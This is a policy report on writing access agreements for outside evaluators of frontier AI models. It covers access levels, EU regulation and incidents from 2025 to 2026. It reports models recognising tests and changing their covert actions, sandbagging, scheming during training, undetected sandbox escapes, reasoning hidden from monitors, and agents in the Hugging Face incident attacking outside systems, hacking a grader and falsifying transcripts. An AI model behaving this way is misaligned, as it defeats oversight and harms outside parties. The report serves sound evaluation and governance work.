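# Writing Audit Access Rules for AI Capabilities That Do Not Yet Exist

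## What an access agreement settles, and how new capabilities get past it

Companies that build the most advanced AI models let some outsiders examine them, often before release. The outsiders want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might act against its developer's wishes. An access agreement is the contract, or the legal order in its place, that sets what these outsiders may see, use, ask and report. It is usually written before anyone has tested the model, and sometimes before the developer has trained it, so the terms depend on a guess about what the model will be able to do. If the guess is wrong, both sides can follow every term and still miss an important capability. An unforeseen capability is something a model can do that nobody named or planned for when writing the access rule.

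### The parties, and where their rights come from

The developer trains the model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims. Two of the best known are METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research, which specialises in studying scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

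The United States government tests AI models itself and also sets terms for reviewing them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on systems never released to the public, as The Next Web reported. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards so that its staff can look for dangerous abilities the safeguards might hide. In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). The public does not know which models the framework covers or what thresholds apply, and so cannot check how it would handle a capability its drafters had not planned for.

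A contract binds only the parties who sign it, and a developer can refuse to sign, bargain the terms down or let the agreement lapse. A legal power lets a public authority demand access whether or not the developer likes it. Either can go out of date. The practical difference shows when a question comes up that the wording does not answer. Someone then holds what economists call the residual control right, the right to decide whatever a contract leaves unsettled, and under a private contract that is normally the developer, because the developer has the model. A regulator with a broadly worded power can demand the new thing and leave the developer to object. (A regulator with a narrowly worded one is not much better off than a contractor.)

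Contracts can also explicitly leave decisions to the developer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the right to redact information from the report before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is between a contract and a legal requirement. Companies choose whether to sign it, but those that do take on duties to evaluators that no individual evaluator had to negotiate. One is to give evaluators "appropriate" access, and much of the argument is about what "appropriate" means.

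### What the developer grants: the model, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts that people tend to treat as one: access to the model, information about the model, and time to work on it.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, such as a question about growing a pathogen and the model's answer. Grey-box access adds some internals or extra information, such as log-probabilities, from which an evaluator can calculate how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in a thousand tries. An evaluator with black-box access needs about 3,000 independent tries for a 95% chance of seeing it, while an evaluator with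 log-probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activity. An evaluator could, for instance, train a probe, a small detector that reads the internal activity for patterns associated with lying. Apollo Research, summarising a 2024 paper on which this classification draws, argued for white-box work on the grounds that good behaviour is more reassuring when the evaluator can also see what produced it.

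These labels are loose enough that they can mislead a drafter. Charnock and colleagues classify access as black-box even when the evaluator can use "helpful-only" versions, which have had no training to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the safety filters. An evaluator with those options is far better placed than one with the public product, though both see only inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, counts as grey-box when the evaluator supplies the data and as white-box when the evaluator also sets the loss function, the formula that the training minimises. A contract that specifies only "grey-box access" leaves the developer a good deal of discretion, so it is safer to list the methods.

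Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, and a leaked record of how an evaluator bypassed the safeguards would help an attacker. The usual answer is structured access, meaning controlled use of a model through technical and legal channels. The evaluator sends requests through an interface, and the weights stay on the developer's servers.

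Information covers the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. Disclosure of test results can range from a bare assurance (OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones) to full reports and transcripts. Evaluators need such information to interpret results correctly. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, for example, the evaluator needs the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) to judge whether the model was unable to answer or was instructed not to.

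The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had one week. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less mostly rely on existing tools, because they don't have time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. This is a particular problem for unforeseen capabilities, which existing tests are unlikely to cover. During a long window, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one the evaluator tested.

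Generous terms in one part of an access agreement do not make up for restrictive terms in another. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret cue triggers, can be very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. Similarly, an evaluator with only five working days can make little use of a thousand pages of documentation.

From these parts the authors assembled three access levels, which they match to three standards that the Code gives for "appropriate".

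| Level | Model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, earlier versions from training, visible reasoning and filters that switch off | Mostly minimal: topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
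| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Adds tool configurations and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full internal activity, custom loss functions, direct access to filters | Adds a breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

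Even AL1 calls for four times as long as the Sonnet evaluators had. At the other end of the scale, the authors knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model as of January 2026. They worked from public information and expect to revise the levels as practice changes.

A harder problem with the last column is that it bases the level of access on the size of the jump in capability, which the evaluation is meant to determine. A developer who expects a minor update will offer AL1, the level least likely to show that the jump is larger than expected.

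### Four kinds of surprise

Suppose a developer and an evaluator agree in January that the evaluator may test the developer's next model for help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks. The evaluator will have black-box access to the final checkpoint (a version of the model saved at a particular point in training) for 20 business days before release. This is a decent agreement by the standards of 2025. A new capability can get past it if it grows faster than the parties expected, is one they never listed, weakens the test itself, or causes harm at a stage the agreement doesn't cover.

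Growth in cyberattack ability can be hard to measure even though cyberattack is on the list, because the evaluator's tests also date from January. If the new model solves all of them, the evaluator learns only that it is at least as good as the hardest test requires, and has the rest of the 20 days to build harder ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Ability can also rise after the evaluation ends, sometimes without any change to the weights the evaluator tested. Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, made this point in an early post on when to test. A developer may connect a released model to new tools or let customers fine-tune it, and advances by third parties may let users draw out abilities that no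 one had seen.

An evaluator may have no right to pursue an ability that nobody listed. In the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. In Amodei's account, agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. Most lists would include hacking, but probably very few would include devotion to a group of fellow agents, and an evaluator questioning one copy of a model at a time would be unlikely to notice it. Under the specimen agreement, an evaluator who did notice such behavior could not insist on more time or deeper access to investigate, and might not be free to report it.

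Some abilities make test results less reliable. The main example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that a model with this ability and a capacity for deception could appear benign in tests and act differently once deployed. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, has a similar effect. In these cases, an evaluator may complete every check on the list and find no problems, but the result means little, and repeating the same black-box test will not help much. Apollo proposes deeper access, including white-box access, so that evaluators do not have to take behaviour at face value.

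The remaining gap is timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may come with internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work, often long before release. A misaligned model might run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Other risks depend less on the model than on the company, for instance on whether the company monitors every place where staff use the model. Apollo says it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is still true that a test cannot catch an incident that happened before the test began.

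Whether outsiders could do much with access to training is less certain. Apollo Research, which makes the case for independent assessment of training runs, concedes that developers know their own runs better than a third party feasibly could. But it argues that detecting scheming takes skills that building products does not, and that an outside body can bring those skills together and spread the work across several developers. Apollo says this works only if such assessments become the norm, rather than a one-off with a single cooperative company.

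A real event can fall into more than one of these categories. The Hugging Face incident involved a listed ability, an unlisted one and an uncovered stage. The distinctions still matter because each problem needs a different fix. Changing the specimen agreement from black-box to white-box access would help against a model that behaves well only under test, but would do nothing about training. Adding "any other dangerous capability" to the list would let the evaluator follow up a surprise, but the evaluator would still have only 20 days.

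### Where practice stood in December 2026

By then, company leaders had promised much more than the specimen agreement did. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who come from outside the company but work inside it. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others. He cited the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison makes the pledge look slightly stronger than it is, since an invited evaluator lacks a bank supervisor's public authority.

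Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team this kind of access, was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had opened early discussions with Hugging Face. Huo's NPR report, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), said that OpenAI was also expanding its work with outside evaluators, and raised doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The warning in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies to all of these promises.

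The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is a one-page document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Its "four layers of controls and auditing" include independent oversight at board level and checks by evaluators from outside the company, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) in Axios. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that it creates no legally binding rules, so an evaluator turned away by a signatory could not enforce it. The people involved read its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" very differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,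 2026) set out principles for legislation alongside the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. For now, what an embedded evaluator in the United States may see depends mainly on what the developer has agreed to.

### Four approaches to drafting

Drafters can borrow from four main approaches, alone or in combination, to write terms that still work if their predictions are wrong. Capability-triggered clauses change an evaluator's access when a specified measurement reaches a specified level. Structured access provides a controlled channel to the model, which the parties can later widen without starting again. Post-market surveillance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, requires the maker to look for and report harm for as long as the product is on sale. Open-ended inspection, used in nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, gives inspectors the right to investigate matters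 that nobody declared or listed beforehand.

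## Access terms that were overtaken, 2025 to 2026

Two failures of access terms are documented publicly in enough detail to diagnose. In the first, models became able to recognise tests, and evaluators with ordinary access couldn't measure how much that mattered. In the second, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and three outside researchers investigated under terms that the parties wrote after the break-in.

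### Models that recognise a test

A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, writes out a chain of thought before it answers or acts, and sometimes guesses there that it is being tested. In a joint project, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited this text to see whether the guess affected what the model did. They counted covert actions, which are roughly things the model did while hiding them from the people it was working for. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

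The two comparisons start from different baselines, so each must be read separately. But their results go in the same direction, which is the main reason to think the guess influenced the behaviour rather than just occurring alongside it.

An evaluator who could see only outputs would have measured the 13.2% but could not have discovered the 24.2%. Such an evaluator can change the model's input, for example by adding a line saying that the situation is real. (A suspicious model may well treat that line as another hint.) But the experiment requires changing text that the model itself has produced, which standard black-box access doesn't allow. Apollo could do it because OpenAI was its partner in a research project. An evaluator running a routine pre-release test on the same model would probably not have had that option.

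The problem is worse when the model doesn't write down its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked for test awareness in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, using probes built from contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that turns internal activity into text. They found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words, so someone who read everything the model wrote would have missed most of it. With a later technique, natural language autoencoders, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

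Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. This resembles the o3 experiment, but it required intervening on the model's internal activity, which is even further beyond what an evaluator with access only to inputs and outputs can do.

Test awareness seems to have become more common since, although the published figures don't form a single series. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's chief executive, gave rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in late 2026 used a stricter criterion. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected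 the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. About 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or size. The o3 experiment measured this effect, but in a model that is now well over a year old. To measure it in a current model, outsiders need either the developer's help or an access term that lets them run the experiment themselves.

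White-box access has limits. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small detectors to pick out lies told by four large language models, and varied how much of each model's internals a detector could use. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output made a crucial difference, but access to deeper layers did not. When the detector's training data didn't include the kind of lie being tested, more access didn't always help, but a larger detector did. Unfamiliar lies are a reasonable stand-in for unforeseen capabilities, so a drafter shouldn't assume that the deepest access will reveal those capabilities. The result depends on the task, however. Access was decisive when the detectors had to spot a developer passing off a model's response to one input as its response to another.

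### Reasoning that models no longer write down

A right to read the raw chain of thought looked fairly generous in 2025, and Charnock and colleagues include visible reasoning even in their lowest level of access. That right is losing value. The UK AI Security Institute's report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The researchers found many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

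One of the institute's measures is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). No model the institute had tested earlier could solve problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

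In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

Another experiment is relevant to agreements that provide only a log of a model's actions. The institute asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with 32% for a newer model that the institute identified only by the codename Derwent and below 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so about 16% of all its runs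 ended in an undetected escape. The researchers tested a version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex steps.

The institute saw no sign that these trends would reverse on their own. Part of the cause may be better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If so, each stronger base model could do more reasoning without writing it down, even if the developer is careful later in training. Access terms for the next model should allow for the possibility that its written reasoning will reveal less than the current model's.

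The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Its summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), treats the ability to understand an incident afterwards as part of oversight. Events in the summer of 2026 showed that this ability also depends on access.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on tens of thousands of AI agents that were each supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The model responsible for most of the activity was an internal research prototype that "was not intended for release",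 according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work in unusual detail. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could publish the general scope and terms, and without that permission outsiders could learn much less from the case. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

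The parties reached their agreement on 29 July. It listed seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether they were in internal use or only under test
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, in sequence
- how they reasoned
- whether they took active steps to conceal their actions
- whether and how separate copies of the models collaborated
- whether the nature of the test contributed to the behaviour

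OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement excluded everything else, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the compromise extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The first six questions have close counterparts in an earlier METR post on how to investigate a misaligned model's behaviour. The agreement omits three topics from that post: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The seven questions are mostly about what happened in July, but an evaluator usually most wants to know what to expect from the next model, which is what the three omitted topics are about.

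The investigators could not query the main model. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and talked to nine OpenAI researchers. These records are good evidence of what the agents did and said, but much weaker evidence of what they would have done if the target had been, say, a hospital.

Another incident that month shows what investigators can learn when they can still run the model. During a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model through simulated replications of the evaluation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They also found similar results in models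 from other providers. Investigators could not have established either finding from transcripts of the original incident.

Time was the term that most obviously needed changing. The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received a much fuller set of 1,196 only on the third visit. Until then, they had thought a name that kept appearing on the message board referred to a project phase. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had been organising the work of hundreds of others. A report written after the agreed two days would presumably have got this wrong.

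OpenAI was also generous in ways the original plan evidently hadn't anticipated. It raised the limit on the investigators' analysis from 40 million tokens (small chunks of text) a minute to 400 million. When its cybersecurity filters interfered with their work, it gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. They call that version "crucial". They think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", which seems fair as a judgement of how OpenAI treated them. The terms themselves are a less reassuring precedent, since the investigation went well largely because OpenAI kept agreeing to go beyond them.

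Even with the extra days, nobody could read that much material, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. They caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied to them. Agents had also deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

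Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation and note that the incident didn't trigger mandatory reporting. OpenAI says it also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

### OpenAI's reasons for the limits

Wijk and colleagues record OpenAI's reasons for particular limits, which don't amount to a general case for a narrow investigation. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on the first date and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and restricted it from research access, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. To protect intellectual property, it limited the published report to thirty verbatim snippets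 of the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred.

The dates are sensible for the attack on Hugging Face but harder to defend for the models' habit of setting up unauthorised ways to communicate. By OpenAI's account, agents had been doing that in training since May, and the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't justify barring outsiders from ever questioning the model under supervision in a sealed environment, an option that OpenAI's stated reason doesn't address.

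A better argument for narrow terms is that they are quicker to agree on. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way when the outsiders arrived, and Wijk and colleagues think it very valuable to bring independent researchers in early. An investigation of seven questions in August may well be more useful than one of twenty the following spring, as long as there is some way to add questions later.

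### Testing that came too late

On 5 July, two days before the test runs that led to the breach, Apollo Research published *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a general argument against relying on tests of the final checkpoint. The paper starts from two conditions, both of which a scheming model would have to meet to escape detection. The model has to be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing egregious while its developers have effective oversight. Its reasoning also has to be obscure enough that nobody can work out how it would act in other circumstances.

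A model might not meet both conditions from the start. Partway through training, it might openly reason about playing along with its training to protect its own goals. By the final checkpoint, this reasoning may no longer be visible, either because the model has internalised it or because further training has suppressed the signs of it. An evaluator with only the final checkpoint would see a well-behaved model, but could catch the problem with access to the intermediate checkpoints, where the reasoning was still visible. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this scenario but considers it likely. It also concedes that scheming might emerge undetectably throughout training, in which case earlier access would not help.

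Apollo later pointed out, correctly, that such tests came too late to catch the Hugging Face incident. But the incident gives little support to the more worrying part of the argument, about concealment. In a shorter post with the same title as the joint report, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their reasoning about cheating was often explicit, and a person who had read the right transcripts in May or June could have seen much of it. The incident does show that a test tied to release can miss a model altogether. OpenAI never intended to release this one, so even thorough pre-release tests would not have covered it. Hobbhahn told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

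### Four failures to look for in a draft

The weak points in the terms were fairly easy to see, although the surprises in both cases were hard to predict. A term can lock in the object tested, the method, the stage or the questions, and each of these restrictions shows in the wording and later in the work.

| What the term freezes | Wording to look for | Sign that events have overtaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
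| The object | "The Model" means one named version, or a model intended for release | Incidents involve systems the evaluator has never had |
| The method | A closed list of techniques, or access to outputs only | The developer publishes measurements that the evaluator cannot reproduce |
| The stage | Access starts at the final checkpoint, or counts back from the release date | The earliest warning signs are older than the evaluator's access |
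| The questions | A complete list, with everything else out of scope | The evaluator finds leads and has no right to follow them |

An access agreement that covered only the models OpenAI planned to release would have left out the research prototype, and one that covered the prototype only as a single copy would not have covered the 1,200 copies acting together. A drafter should therefore check whether the agreement covers internal models and groups of agents.

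Probably the easiest way to check whether an agreement's terms on method have fallen behind is to compare the developer's published results with the outside evaluator's. The terms have fallen behind if, for example, the developer reports that a model was aware of a test without saying so, but the evaluator can only count the times the model mentions a test. Apollo proposes parity, which would give outside evaluators the kinds of access that the developer's own evaluators used.

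A short deadline can also limit evaluators to their existing methods, even if the agreement permits any technique. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes Anthropic's documentation on Claude Opus 4.6. (An AI model compiled its list of timelines, with human spot checks, so it is a lead rather than a firm source.) Apollo received its first checkpoint on 24 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. That was more useful than a clean result from outdated tests, because readers could tell that something was missing.

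Freezing the stage is easy to diagnose after an incident by comparing the date of the incident with the date investigators had an access agreement. OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards in May, but the outside investigators had no agreement until the end of July. Before an incident, the drafter can check for the problem by asking what the evaluator would be entitled to see on an ordinary day in the middle of training. Many pre-release agreements would not entitle the evaluator to see anything at that point.

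The parties to the Hugging Face investigation wrote their list of questions more than two weeks after the attack ended, when they already knew roughly what had happened, but the list still went out of date. During the investigation, a researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why so many of them took instructions from strangers on a message board, and it would matter a great deal for any later model with similar training. Investigating it was out of scope, as was finding out whether the prototype might have influenced OpenAI's public models indirectly, for example by generating their training data.

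## Setting the scope: a list, a purpose or parity with staff

A closed list of access types can exclude an unexpected lead, as the closed list of questions did in the Hugging Face investigation. Two other ways to word scope are common. A purpose standard gives the evaluator whatever access suits the aim of the evaluation. A staff parity clause bases the evaluator's access on what the developer's employees can reach.

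### Deciding in advance or deciding later

Lawyers know this choice as the one between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, gave the best-known economic account of it in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance what drivers may do and a court only has to establish how fast the car was going. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because the court must also decide, after the event, what counts as excessive. Kaplow distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content, so a rule can be lenient or strict, and simple or very complicated.

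A rule takes a lot of work to write because somebody has to decide in advance the right answer for every situation it covers, including those that never come up. A standard takes little work to write but more to apply, since drivers have to guess what a court will think, or hire a lawyer to guess, and the court still has to work out the answer. If the same situation will arise thousands of times, it makes sense to do the work once and write a rule. If situations are rare and differ from one another, it takes less work to wait and decide each one as it arises.

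On this reasoning, access to AI models looks like a good subject for standards. A few developers deal with a few evaluators, every model is different, and much of the effort put into a detailed list would go to capabilities that never appear. But some questions come up in every evaluation, such as how many days the evaluator has and whether the safety filters are switched off. Arguing each time about what is "appropriate" on these points would be wasteful, so they belong in a list.

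Kaplow assumes that a court or an agency gives the standard its content. A private access agreement often has nobody in that role, so the developer, which normally holds the residual control right, settles any disagreement. A purpose standard that works well in a statute can therefore be worth very little in a contract unless the parties name somebody else to apply it.

Drafters can write a staff parity clause in one line, like a standard, and the parties apply it like a rule, by checking what access the developer's staff have. Drafters don't have to foresee what access an evaluator will need, because the developer keeps deciding what access its own staff need. When its researchers get a new tool for reading a model's internal activity, the evaluator gets it too. The drawback is that the developer can change the evaluator's access by changing its employees' access.

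| | Closed list | Purpose standard | Staff parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | "Inputs, outputs and log-probabilities of Model X" | "Access appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | "Access equal to that of the developer's risk-assessment staff" |
| Writing it | Expensive, because drafters need to know the systems and methods | Cheap, apart from stating the objectives well | Cheap, apart from choosing the right staff |
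| Applying it | Cheap | Expensive, because any request can turn into an argument | Cheap if the evaluator can see what staff can reach |
| Usual dispute | Whether to amend the list | What is appropriate, and who decides | Which staff, and for which tasks |
| A new method | Excluded until the parties amend | Included if it serves the objectives | Included once the relevant staff have it |

### The European regulation, phrase by phrase

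European Union law now uses all three wordings in a single article. The underlying power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and is set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, may evaluate a model to check whether the company is complying with the Act, if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after the Act's scientific panel of independent experts issues a formal alert.

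Before an evaluation, the AI Office has to consult the AI Board, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for not providing access. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so an outside evaluator can act with public authority.

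Article 92 is vague about access. It mentions APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model, "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company could have spent months disputing whether that included the model's weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July and now in force, supplies the detail. The wording of its Article 2 deserves a close reading.

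The access that the Commission requests must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Under this purpose standard, the Commission can ask for anything the objectives call for, and the company can object to anything they don't. The scope of access therefore depends heavily on how the Commission words the objective in its request. "To investigate risks from loss of control" leaves room to examine a capability that nobody expected, while "to measure help with making nerve agents" leaves almost none.

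The list that follows opens with "may include" and covers APIs, internal access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The last item may be the most useful for models that recognise tests. The o3 experiment and Anthropic's suppression of test awareness both arguably modified a model's system state, but Article 2 doesn't define "system state", so a company could contest that reading.

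Because the list is open, an omission does less damage. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked the Commission to make clear that its powers cover versions of a model without safety mitigations as well as the version with them. The final Article 2 does not mention versions without mitigations. A closed list would probably therefore deny evaluators access to them, but under the open list the Commission can still request them, on the grounds that nobody can measure a model's underlying abilities through its refusals.

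Under the staff parity clause, access "may include but is not limited to all levels of access" that the provider grants its employees. An ordinary parity clause caps an evaluator's access at staff level, but this one lets the Commission go further. Because the clause uses "may", staff-level access is not automatic, and the Commission has to request it and connect it to the objectives.

The company must then ensure that the access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This makes the company responsible for making the access work in practice. The requirement would presumably rule out a connection too slow for large experiments, or a safety filter that blocks the evaluator's own analysis, as OpenAI's cybersecurity filters did during the Hugging Face investigation. The Commission can set minimum requirements for latency and throughput. It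 can also make the company disable logs that track the evaluation, which Uuk supports because a company that could follow the testing might adapt the model's behaviour in response.

The power narrows when the Commission uses it, because each decision to request access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the time limit. The regulation sets a standard, but every decision has to contain something like a list, and an evaluator who discovers something strange in the third week may find that the decision doesn't cover it. Another paragraph of Article 2 requires the company to enable access to all the elements of the model "which are necessary" for the aims in Article 92. The regulation is only months old, and it is unclear whether that paragraph can extend a decision that lists less. The Commission would be wise to word its decisions broadly or be ready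 to issue a second one quickly.

Article 2 also applies only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". It greatly widens what the Commission can see of a model but does not settle which models the Commission can examine. The research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack shows why that matters.

### "Appropriate" in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice also requires access to be "appropriate", but gives much less detail about what that means. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quotes the Code's basic requirement that signatories ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code defines appropriate access roughly as access that is suitable and necessary for the intended purpose.

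Since following best practice is enough to satisfy the Code, the standard depends partly on what other companies do. If they begin to offer white-box access, the standard should rise without an amendment to the Code. But if every developer offers black-box access for a week, a company can plausibly claim that it follows common practice. The main protection against such short access periods is the figure of 20 business days, a rule within the broader standard that a single week clearly fails to meet. It is much harder to show that black-box access falls short of "appropriate".

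The other difference is that under Article 2 the Commission decides what access its evaluation needs, whereas under the Code the company decides first and the regulator may or may not question the decision later.

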